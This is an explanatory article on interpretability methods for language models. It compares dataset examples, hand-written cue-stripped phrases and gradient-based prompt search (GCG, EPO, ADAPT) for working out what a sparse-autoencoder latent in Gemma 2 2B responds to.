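# Do cue-stripped and gradient-built inputs reveal how a model computes a feature?

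## What a cue-stripped input is meant to show

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these lists, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the intermediate numbers stand for. In much of this work, a researcher picks an internal component and looks for the property of the input that it responds to. Researchers call such a property a feature if the model represents it internally.

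The simplest component is a neuron, a single unit in one layer. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given input. Neurons are awkward to study, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One unit of the SAE is a latent, and each latent is a candidate feature. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, latent $i$ has the activation

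$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $x$ is the list of the model's activations at one token, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns in training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. To get back an approximation of $x$, one multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the products, plus a constant. Training penalises the error of the approximation and also the total amount of activation, so most latents stay at zero on most tokens. The dictionaries in that work held between about 1 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

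### A latent that seems to be about cats

Google DeepMind has published SAEs for the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One SAE for layer 24, near the end of the model's 26 layers, has 16,384 latents, and number 4414 looks like a latent for cats. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, lists its density as 0.171%, so it activates on about one token in 600. In the site's list of the tokens whose scores the latent raises most, " cat" is first with 2.02, and " cats" (1.87), " feline" (1.74) and " kitty" (1.59) are in the top ten.

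That list of promoted tokens is evidence about the latent's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of a component into what causes it to activate and what happens once it has, and the promoted tokens describe only the second. A latent that makes the model more likely to output "cat" may well activate on text about cats. It might also activate wherever "cat" is a likely next word, such as after "the mouse ran away from the".

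Neuronpedia also lists three labels for latent 4414, all written by language models: "references to cats and related contexts", "cats, felines, or cat-related topics" and "feral cats". If "feral cats" were the right label, household vocabulary would have little to do with the latent, because feral cats seldom appear in cosy writing about pets.

### Why passages from a dataset do not settle it

To find out what activates a latent, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages with the highest activations, known as the latent's maximally activating examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each of their features with passages from its top 20. In an invented example, the top passage for latent 4414 reads "My cat curled up in my lap and started to purr." The sentence mentions an animal, contains the letters c-a-t, uses pet vocabulary ("lap", "purr")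 and has an affectionate tone. It would rank high whether the latent responded to any one of these cues or needed all four. Nineteen more passages about people's pets would do little to distinguish these possibilities.

Everything on that list apart from the animal is a cue, meaning something that tends to occur with the concept but isn't the concept itself. Spelling is a cue that causes trouble in practice. Neuronpedia has a latent labeled as medical terms that contain "cat", such as cataracts and catheters, yet " paws" is among the tokens the latent promotes most. A latent in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, has three labels on Neuronpedia: one for disasters or catastrophic events, one for the word "cat" and its variations, and one for words that contain "cat" or relate to cats. The word "catastrophe" may be why the labels differ, though that is a guess. In layer 2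 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists a latent whose ten most promoted tokens are all spellings of "cat" or "cats", with no " feline" among them. The label for a latent in layer 14 of the same model joins two hypotheses, the word "cat" and "references to feline topics".

More text does not necessarily fix this. If the cues accompany the animal everywhere in the dataset, a larger sample still can't separate them, and it makes a mistaken reading look better supported. A different dataset may change the answer altogether. Sharkey and colleagues describe work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which human annotators saw very different meanings in the same internal directions depending on which dataset the top examples came from. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) adds that correlational methods can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned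 nothing.

A list of top examples also contains only passages where the latent activated. These passages can support the claim that cats are present whenever the latent is active, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the inputs with strong activations all fitted the proposed interpretation. But the list can't show sensitivity, which is whether the latent activates whenever cats are present. If latent 4414 stayed at zero on every dry zoological mention of a cat, its top 20 examples would be the same. Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was harder to measure.

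### The case for constructing an input

A researcher can instead write the passage that the dataset lacks. For example, the invented phrase "feline entity" still refers to a cat or another member of the cat family, but it lacks the letters c-a-t and pet words such as "lap" and "purring", and it is unlikely to be used fondly. The hypotheses that led to the same prediction for the pet sentence now lead to different ones. A latent for the animal should activate, while a latent for the spelling, the pet vocabulary or the tone should not. "Feline entity" is a cue-stripped input, which keeps the concept and removes the cues that usually accompany it. Cue-stripped inputs are a kind of constructed input, which researchers make for a test, as opposed to natural inputs of the kind found in the model's training data.

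Rewording removes cues from an existing input, while gradient search, the other main way to construct an input, adds whatever raises the target activation. An algorithm estimates how each possible change to the input would affect that activation and keeps the changes that increase it. Olah and colleagues argue for this approach because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". A dataset contains only combinations that occur in the world, so purring appears alongside cats whether or not it contributes to the activation. In gradient search, nothing favours adding purring if it does not raise the activation.

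Their best illustration is a neuron in GoogLeNet. The first optimised image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which on its own might suggest that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, with a term in the objective that pushed the images to differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. The case counts in favour of constructed inputs because they led to the better hypothesis, but the first one had suggested a worse hypothesis, and natural images were needed to check the answer.

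Cardoso and colleagues restate the argument for language models, with SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B as their test cases. For a target latent $i$ they look for the prompt

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_i(x)$$

that is, the text $x$ on which the latent's activation is highest. One of their reasons for preferring this to a search through a dataset is the old one about correlated features. If all the passages about some topic happen to be in one language, for example, the top examples cannot show whether the latent responds to the topic or to the language. Another is that the datasets researchers search are typically smaller than the data the model trained on, so the most telling examples may be missing. They also count it as an advantage that a constructed input causes the activation, which makes the evidence causal from the start.

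That last claim is right. If "feline entity" activates latent 4414, the phrase caused the activation, and no coincidence in a dataset can explain it. But the activation doesn't show how the phrase caused it.

### The worry about strange inputs

The objection to constructed inputs is that a model may handle a strange input differently from the inputs it learned on. Olah and colleagues raised it themselves. When they optimised images without any constraint, they got high-frequency noise that means nothing to a person and does not occur in photographs, but to which the network responds strongly. They linked these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to provoke a wrong response. Constraining the search makes the images look more natural, but the more closely an optimised image must resemble real data, the more it reproduces that data's correlations.

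Cue-stripping has the same trade-off in a milder form. "Feline entity" is grammatical English rather than noise, but the cues that the researcher removed also made the text ordinary, so the better the phrase isolates the concept, the less it resembles the training data. Sharkey and colleagues note a similar problem with methods that alter an input to see which parts matter, because the altered input can take the model off its training distribution and elicit unusual behaviour.

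Gradient search over text usually produces gibberish, but Cardoso and colleagues doubt that this is a defect. A search for a prompt that makes a model misbehave can succeed through many different mechanisms, whereas a search that targets one latent fixes the mechanism in advance. They therefore think the second kind of search does not need fluent text to stay on target. Three raters scored prompts for 60 latents on a five-point scale of how recognisable the latent's pattern was. For the basic gradient method, prompts with higher activations got better scores (a correlation of 0.645), and prompts that activated the latent more strongly than the best dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable, whether or not they were gibberish. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made no significant difference.

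This is evidence that strange prompts can still be meaningful, but it doesn't show how they activate the latent. The raters judged the text of the prompt, and they were given an explanation of the latent and its top dataset examples, which makes a pattern easier to spot. A prompt can contain a recognisable cat word and still activate the latent by an unusual route. The search targets the latent's activation and does not constrain how the input produces it.

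Visual neuroscientists have had this argument too, about neurons rather than latents. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defended artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings. They argued that when an experimenter shows natural images and collects those that made a neuron fire, correlations among the images hide the reason. The neuron may respond to a given pattern, or that pattern may only accompany another one that drives the response. By their account, synthetic stimuli had led to every important extension of the standard model of how neurons in the primary visual cortex respond, and natural images had led to none. They thought natural images should be used to test models built with artificial stimuli. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, took the other side in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. They acknowledged that most ideas about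 sensory processing came from simple stimuli, but held that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the visual system performs its natural function.

Rust and Movshon's position applies only partly to language models. They allowed that natural stimuli may be the best or only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, and a latent near the end of a language model is more like those neurons than like neurons in the primary visual cortex. In *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, Victor (2026) argues that both sides of the continuing dispute want stimuli that cover a wide range of inputs and "drive the normal physiological mechanisms". He also reports that computer-generated images can push visual neurons beyond the range of activity that natural images produce, and speculates that this activity may differ in kind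 as well as degree.

### Four readings of one result

Suppose a researcher feeds "feline entity" to the model and records the activation of latent 4414. The result has at least four possible interpretations.

- The phrase activates the latent through the usual mechanism, the same internal components that respond to ordinary text about cats. The latent then encodes the animal, or something close to it, and does not need the cues.
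- The phrase activates the latent through some other mechanism. "Feline entity" sounds a little like a crossword clue, for instance, and the latent might activate because "cat" is the likely answer. If ordinary crossword clues have the same effect, the latent has a second genuine trigger. If no natural text does, the response is an artefact of the phrase's odd form.
- The phrase fails to activate the latent because the latent encodes the cues. Without the spelling, the pet words or the tone, there is nothing left for it to respond to.
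- The phrase fails because it is too strange. The model does not connect "feline entity" with cats firmly enough for the latent to activate, though a vet's note about "the feline patient" might have managed it with the same cues missing.

A researcher cannot tell from the activation which reading is correct. In an invented example, the latent reaches 40 on the sentence about the purring cat. If it reaches 35 on "feline entity", it may represent the animal, or an artefact may have produced the activation. If it stays at zero, it may depend on cues, or the phrase may just have been a bad one.

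A value of 9 would be even harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues found that their features became less specific as activations weakened, and offered several possible reasons: activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, the input might be only loosely related to the concept, the SAE might have separated its latents imperfectly, or other features might be interfering. Any of these could explain a 9. To choose among the explanations, the researcher needs to know what happened inside the model between the phrase and the latent, and how the latent responds to ordinary text that lacks the same cues.

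## Building an input by gradient search

To write "feline entity" by hand, a researcher must already suspect that the latent responds to cats. Gradient search requires only a starting text and a target, such as the activation of latent 4414. The researcher works out afterwards which part of the result matters.

### Why images are easier than text

An image is a grid of numbers, and a neuron's activation is a differentiable function of those numbers, so we can compute how fast the activation changes as each pixel gets brighter. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* starts from random noise, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

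Text doesn't allow small shifts, because each token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". One can shift a token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model first turns it into, but the shifted embedding generally belongs to no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that replacing it with the nearest token's embedding can leave the activation low.

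Another workaround replaces each token with an adjustable blend of tokens. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) did this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, and the resulting inputs activated the target neurons more strongly than anything the researchers found in a large corpus. Thompson and colleagues describe this as moderate success on smaller models and note that a later attempt with the same trick on BERT failed.

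### Ranking the possible swaps

More recent methods use real tokens throughout, and use the gradient only to guess which swaps are worth trying. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of guessing for text classifiers. It writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same row that the model would have looked up. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative, so the activation has a derivative with respect to every entry of the vector, including the zeros that stand for tokens not in the prompt.

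Write $x_{t,v}$ for the entry that belongs to token $v$ at position $t$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at that position changes $x_{t,a}$ from 1 to 0 and $x_{t,b}$ from 0 to 1. To first order, the activation $f$ changes by

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,a}}$$

Suppose the prompt is "The small entity slept" and the derivatives at the second position, invented for this example, are 0.4 for "small", 3.0 for "feline" and −0.3 for "wooden". Replacing "small" with "feline" has an estimated effect of 3.0 − 0.4 = +2.6, and replacing it with "wooden" has an estimated effect of −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7, so "feline" goes on the shortlist.

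Gradient search is fast because one run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives, are enough to estimate the effect of every swap at every position. Getting exact values would require running the model once per swap, or about a million times for a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The formula is only approximate. The derivative for token $v$ is the gradient at position $t$ multiplied by $v$'s embedding, so the formula takes the slope at the old embedding and extends it in a straight line to the new one. Embeddings of different tokens can be far apart, and the model's response may not be close to linear between them. In the invented example, the real effect of "feline" might be +1.1 or negative.

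When an SAE latent is zero, its gradient is also zero because ReLU is flat there, so the gradient gives no basis for choosing between swaps. A search can avoid this by using the ReLU's input, $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, which still changes while the latent is off.

### The basic loop

The standard way to use these rankings is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows when applied to a latent.

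1. Start from a prompt, often a string of random tokens.
2. Run the model forward and backward, and list the most promising replacement tokens at each position.
3. Make a batch of candidates, each of which differs from the current prompt by one swap drawn at random from the lists.
4. Run the model on every candidate and record the latent's actual activation.
5. Keep the best candidate and go back to step 2.

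Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on latents in Gemma 2 2B with ten-token prompts, lists of 512 tokens and 32 candidates per round for 50 rounds. They therefore tried 1,600 candidates per prompt, a tiny sample of the possible swaps.

A misleading gradient wastes trials, but it can't inflate the final activation, because in step 4 the model computes that activation from real tokens. If a prompt is reported to activate latent 4414 at 38, the model did produce that activation when given the prompt.

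### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Nothing in GCG favours readable text, hence the gibberish that it usually produces. Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to look for prompts that activate the target and are also fluent. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

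The first term is the target activation. In the second, a language model $m$ takes the prompt up to token $i$ and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy $H$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually follows, so $H$ is large when that token was unexpected. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average cross-entropy per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity. A perplexity of 91 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among 91 equally likely tokens. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up to reduce the average cross-entropy by one unit.

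The model $m$ can differ from the one under study, as long as both split text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that using larger models as $m$ made the prompts easier for people to understand, though in their experiments they used Pythia-12B, an open language model, as both $m$ and the model under study.

Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing $\lambda$ in advance, because the right value varies with the feature and with how fluent the reader needs the prompt to be. EPO therefore keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it ranks possible swaps for each prompt using the gradient of the whole objective, rather than of the activation alone, and produces 32 variants with one swap each. It then pools all 256 variants and, for each $\lambda$, selects the one with the highest $L_\lambda$. The same variant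 can be selected for several values of $\lambda$. When Thompson and colleagues forbade this, the results were substantially worse.

Both GCG and EPO often get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even though much better prompts exist. EPO restarts every 30 rounds to escape such prompts. It draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best at that weight and discards the other seven. The population is worse right after a restart, but ten rounds later it is typically better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

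A run takes 300 rounds, or about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and produces a set of prompts. In this set, known as a Pareto frontier, no prompt is both less activating and less fluent than another. The set shows the trade-off between fluency and activation, so the researcher can choose a balance after the search instead of guessing beforehand how much weight to give each.

### The "dog" example

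Thompson and colleagues first tried EPO on output tokens, including "dog". The target was the score that Pythia-12B gives "dog" as the next token, minus the highest score that any other token gets. If the difference is positive, "dog" is the model's top prediction. They rejected every prompt that contained the letters d-o-g, in upper or lower case, because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. The table shows four prompts from the resulting curve. The cross-entropies in the last column follow from the perplexities.

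| Prompt | Score difference for "dog" | Perplexity | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 |
| "canine reading Bh triv", followed by punctuation and fragments | 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 |

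EPO keeps all of these prompts because it searches with a range of weights $\lambda$ on cross-entropy. Moving from the "your" prompt to "canine not running" raises the score by 2.27 and cross-entropy by 0.82, which improves the weighted objective only when $\lambda$ is below about 2.75. Moving from there to the near-gibberish raises the score by another 1.38 and cross-entropy by 4.51, which improves the objective only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.31. EPO uses weights on both sides of each threshold.

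"Canine not running" is the same sort of phrase as "feline entity". The search found it because the ban on the usual spelling made it use another word for the animal. No researcher had to think of "canine", and banning "cat" in the same way might turn up cue-stripped phrases for latent 4414 that nobody would have written by hand.

But the ban covered only the spelling. Changing "a" to "your" in the first prompt raised the score by 2.55, presumably because the things people own and might startle are so often dogs. "Your" suggests a household pet, which is the kind of cue that a cue-stripped input should leave out. The search could still use it because a gradient search excludes only the cues that the researcher forbids.

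These prompts make "dog" a likely next word, but the experiment didn't measure whether they activate any internal feature for dogs. A sentence that breaks off at "startle your", for example, doesn't mention a dog. To study what activates a latent, a researcher has to replace $f$ with the latent's activation, which may produce quite different prompts.

### Reading a trade-off curve

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on individual neurons, which is closer to the case of latent 4414. For a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, the curve has seven prompts with activations from 4.61 to 6.78. The most fluent, "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", has a perplexity of 57, and the least fluent has a perplexity above 14,000. All seven contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in the fragment "un", but this overlap alone doesn't show that the neuron needs these words.

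That conclusion would be premature, because the seven prompts came from one run. EPO keeps only one prompt at each restart, and all later prompts descend from it, so they may share words just because no swap happened to remove them. To see which tokens matter, Thompson and colleagues took a finished prompt, used the same gradient ranking to pick 32 replacement tokens for each position, and measured how much each replacement lowered the activation. If every replacement at a position causes a large drop, the exact token there is important. In their examples, the layer-12 neuron responded to words early in the prompt, while a neuron in layer 2 responded mainly to the last few tokens.

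For 50 random directions in each of seven layers, they also compared the best-matching prompt EPO found with the best match in 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. EPO found stronger matches when it could use any text, but the scan did slightly better when they limited EPO to prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, their rough boundary for natural text. Much of EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from strange prompts. Random directions are a harsh test, though, because nothing suggests that the model uses them.

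### Fluent rewriting

SAE latents are a more natural target than random directions, and Cardoso and colleagues credit Shabalin and colleagues (2024) with showing that EPO also works on them. The prompts EPO produced for latents from a small Gemma model were moderately interpretable.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a benchmark. It uses 205 hand-selected latents, 102 from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Llama 3.1 8B. The latents differ in how often they activate, how varied the activating words are, and whether they activate on one token or across a passage. The win rates below are for the 102 Gemma latents.

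The benchmark also introduced two ways of helping EPO out of dead ends. For example, a search that changes one token at a time may never reach a word that the model splits into two tokens, because changing either half alone makes the text worse. In the first method, EPO-Assist, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) reads the current prompts every 50 rounds, without a description of the latent, and writes new ones that follow the same pattern in proper sentences. The second, EPO-Inpainting, freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations every 15 rounds, along with a random selection of the others. LLaDA, which can use the words on both sides of a gap, unlike an ordinary language model, then fills in the remaining positions.

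Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Within that range, plain EPO activated the latent more strongly than the top dataset examples for about 95% of latents. GPT-4o on its own, given those examples and a description of the latent, did so for 17%. Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%. The assisted version beat plain EPO on 57% and lost on 38%.

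The range is generous enough to include prompts that most people would call gibberish, since a cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. With plain EPO, the activations average about three times the dataset maximum. This shows that the search works as an optimiser, but not that the prompts are better examples of the feature, since no ordinary text in the dataset produced activations this high.

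Some individual cases are more persuasive. The top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO's prompts with famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Neuronpedia's label for another latent misled GPT-4o, but the searches showed that the latent mostly activates on the number "1".

The two helpers could put back the cues that cue-stripping is meant to remove. *Feature Visualization* describes a similar method for images, in which a second model keeps the result realistic, and notes that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the second model. The same could happen with text. If EPO uses a language model to turn "feline entity" into a natural sentence, the model may well add cues such as "lap" and "purr".

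### Starting from better prompts

Cardoso and colleagues built ADAPT to deal with dead ends by changing where the search begins. It starts from single tokens, extends each with words to which the model gives high probability, and keeps the extensions that activate the latent most. This beam search needs no gradients. ADAPT can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. If a latent responds only to the token "foo", a search that can only add to the end is likely to produce "foo foo foo", even though a better context before a single "foo" might have raised the activation further.

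The best prompts from this stage go through 25 rounds of refinement. In each round, the method is equally likely to make gradient-ranked swaps, as GCG does, or to try replacement tokens to which the model assigns high probability in that position. It maintains ten prompts in three groups and reserves two places for the best prompts in each group, so one early success can't take over the whole population. The penalty for unnatural text grows during the search, so it constrains the early rounds only lightly. When Cardoso and colleagues added a constant penalty to GCG instead, larger penalty weights produced lower activations.

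ADAPT was tested on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them, than EPO on 78.6%, and than a pure beam search on 84.0%. Human raters also found its prompts easier to interpret than GCG's. GCG did better than the pure beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. Latent 4414 is in one of the last layers, so a plain gradient search may be a poor choice for it.

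In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents, whereas Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, but the comparisons measured different things. Graham and colleagues ignored prompts outside their cross-entropy range, which removed most of what GCG produced, and ran GCG as EPO with a population of one. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency and took the best of six independent GCG prompts, which gave GCG more chances to avoid a dead end. The first comparison is more relevant to a researcher who wants readable prompts, and the second to one who wants to find out whether anything activates the latent at all.

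### Why a failed search proves little

Suppose a search bans "cat" and never gets latent 4414 above 12, although the sentence about the purring pet reaches 40 (both activations are invented). The latent may depend on the spelling, or the search may have missed a prompt that would have worked.

The second possibility is serious because the gradient rankings are noisy. Cardoso and colleagues checked them on 50 latents by revisiting old GCG runs and trying new swaps at each step, 64 from the gradient's shortlist and 64 from the model's own predictions. Among the shortlisted tokens, those near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those further down, though the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Many of the predicted tokens that raised the activation had middling gradient ranks, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting, were near the very bottom, so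 a search that relied on the ranking alone would never have tried them.

The result of a GCG run also depends on chance. On 50 latents weighted towards the difficult ones, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from one prompt written by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens. Runs from the same starting prompt differed only in the random choice of swaps, but the median gap between their best and worst final activations was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. The model-written prompt did better in 62% of the comparisons, so a sensible start helps but doesn't determine the result.

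EPO's results varied even more for one neuron, which responds to phrases such as "for example". In 60 runs from different random starts, Thompson and colleagues got maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the maximum ranged from 0 to 8.6. Someone who ran the search once and got 0 might have concluded that no fluent text activates the neuron.

One prompt that activates the latent without the letters c-a-t is therefore enough to show that the letters aren't necessary, but even a hundred failed runs don't show that they are, because the search may have missed a prompt that works. A researcher can't rule this out, but can make it less likely by repeating the same runs with the ban lifted. If those runs easily reach 40 and the runs with the ban stay near 12, the ban is probably responsible. If neither set gets close to 40, even though a known sentence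 does, the search is too weak to support any conclusion about spelling.

### Penalising cues in the objective

Banning letters is the simplest restriction and is often necessary. In another part of *ContextBench*, the task was to rewrite one sentence in a short story so that a chosen word became the likely continuation. In 8 of the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected, EPO had put the chosen word into the sentence itself. They suggest discarding any candidate that contains the word or one of a small set of banned tokens. That filter would not have caught what EPO did in a story about a politician's healthcare plan. The continuation was meant to be "rash" in the sense of hasty, but EPO made the word likely in its medical sense by mentioning shingles.

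Many cues aren't single words in any case. No list of tokens covers "affectionate tone". If the SAE has a latent that responds to affectionate writing about pets, though, the search can try to keep that latent quiet while it raises the target. An objective for this could be

$$L(t) = \frac{f_i(t)}{a_i} - \lambda\,S(t) - \mu \sum_{j \in C} \frac{f_j(t)}{a_j} - \nu\,c(t)$$

Here $f_i$ is the target latent, $S$ is the mean cross-entropy from EPO, $C$ is the set of latents that represent unwanted cues, and $c$ counts banned words. The formula divides each latent's activation by $a$, its highest value in a dataset, because activations have very different scales across latents. The formula is a sketch that combines parts of the methods above, and none of the papers tested it in this form.

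In an invented example, the sentence about the purring cat brings latent 4414 to 1.0 of its maximum and a pet latent to 0.9, while "feline entity" brings them to 0.7 and 0.1. If we ignore fluency and banned words, the cat sentence scores higher when $\mu$ is 0. When $\mu$ is 0.5, the cat sentence scores 0.55 and "feline entity" scores 0.65, so the search selects "feline entity".

Experiments with the opposite aim, activating two latents together, suggest that objectives of this kind are workable. *Feature Visualization* shows images optimised for two neurons jointly. Cardoso and colleagues did the same for pairs of latents, combining the activations $a$ and $b$ as $(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1})^{10}$, following Shabalin and colleagues. This formula strongly favours balanced activations, since 10 and 0 score 10, while 5 and 5 score 5,120. For a latent for the Marvel films and a latent for magnets, the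 search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which refers to the films' hero Tony Stark. Some pairs failed, especially when both latents respond to narrow stretches of text, since two such patterns may not fit on the same token.

Penalizing latents can cause its own problems. If the pet latent also responds to cats themselves, the penalty steers the search away from the concept being tested. The search may also find text that is plainly about a beloved pet but doesn't activate the pet latent. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the cue is gone, and someone still has to read the prompt to check.

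The search also doesn't constrain how the model reaches the target. Thompson and colleagues would like a search that collects prompts that activate the same feature through different internal circuitry, but they didn't build one. They suggest distinguishing the routes by measuring how strongly components in successive layers are connected.

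## Removing cues by deleting, replacing and rewording

A researcher who already suspects that latent 4414 responds to cats can edit an ordinary sentence instead of running a gradient-based search. The usual edits are to delete the cue words, mask or replace them, substitute invented words, or reword the whole sentence in a drier style. Each of these changes more than the intended cue.

The sentence about the purring pet, "My cat curled up in my lap and started to purr", is a poor starting point because Gemma 2 2B processes text from left to right, so its activations at "cat" depend only on "My cat". Deleting "lap" and "purr" can't change the latent's activation there, even if the latent depends heavily on pet vocabulary. The cues have to come before the animal, as in "After purring in my lap for an hour, my cat fell asleep" (also invented). Where the researcher reads the activation also matters,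 because the maximum over the sentence might come from "purring", while the activation at "cat" shows how the latent responds to that word in context.

### Deleting words

Deleting "purring", "lap" and both uses of "my" leaves "After in for an hour, cat fell asleep". This removes the pet words without adding new ones, but the result is ungrammatical, a third of the words are missing, and "cat" has moved from tenth place to sixth. Deleting a whole phrase disrupts the sentence less. Removing only "in my lap" leaves "After purring for an hour, my cat fell asleep", which is still good English. Deletion works best as a quick first pass, in which the researcher drops each word or phrase in turn and sees which deletions lower the activation.

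Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how misleading the leftovers can be. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ as

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives its original answer $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without that word. In a procedure called input reduction, they used the gradient to estimate these values and kept deleting unimportant words for as long as the answer stayed the same. If the importance values meant what people take them to mean, the words left at the end should have been the ones that justified the answer.

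The reduced inputs were mostly nonsense. One model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The average reduced input was 2.27 words long for questions about a paragraph, 2.30 for questions about an image, and 1.50 for a task in which the model judges how one sentence relates to another. People's score on the paragraph questions fell from 80.58 to 31.72 when they saw the reduced versions. When they had to choose between a reduced question and one shortened at random, they chose each almost equally often.

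Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, but that explanation doesn't carry over directly to a latent. A classifier has to spread its probability over the available answers even when the input is meaningless, whereas a latent can stay at zero. Their attempted remedy, further training to make the models uncertain about reduced inputs, is more relevant. It lengthened the reduced paragraph questions from 2.27 to 4.97 words but barely changed accuracy on normal questions (77.41 before, 78.03 after). The models' behaviour on fragments could therefore change a great deal without much change on ordinary text. If latent 4414 reaches 35 on "cat asleep", that is weak evidence about what it uses in a full sentence.

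### Retraining after removal

A fall in the response is just as hard to interpret, since the damage to the sentence may be what caused it.

The usual test of methods that rank pixels by importance was to remove the top-ranked pixels and measure how far an image classifier's accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) ran a control in which they replaced a random 90% of pixels with the average colour value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on images like these.

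Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore retrains the network after every removal. But retraining produces a different network from the one whose behaviour needed explaining. Also, if two parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can learn to use the positions of the missing pixels as a new cue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the benchmark's scores.

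Retraining doesn't help with latent 4414, because a newly trained Gemma would not have that latent. A matched deletion is a control that needs no retraining. Deleting "in my lap" leaves "After purring for an hour, my cat fell asleep", and deleting "for an hour" leaves "After purring in my lap, my cat fell asleep". Both deletions remove three words and leave a grammatical sentence. If deleting "in my lap" lowers the activation much more than deleting "for an hour", the lap probably matters. If both lower it by the same amount, shortening the sentence may be enough to explain the drop.

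### Masking and replacing words

Masking replaces each cue with a placeholder, so the sentence keeps its length and "cat" keeps its position. BERT can handle these placeholders because it was trained largely to fill them in, but Gemma was trained to predict the next token, so a placeholder is another strange input for it. Another method leaves the words in place and blocks the model's attention to them, so later tokens can't draw on them.

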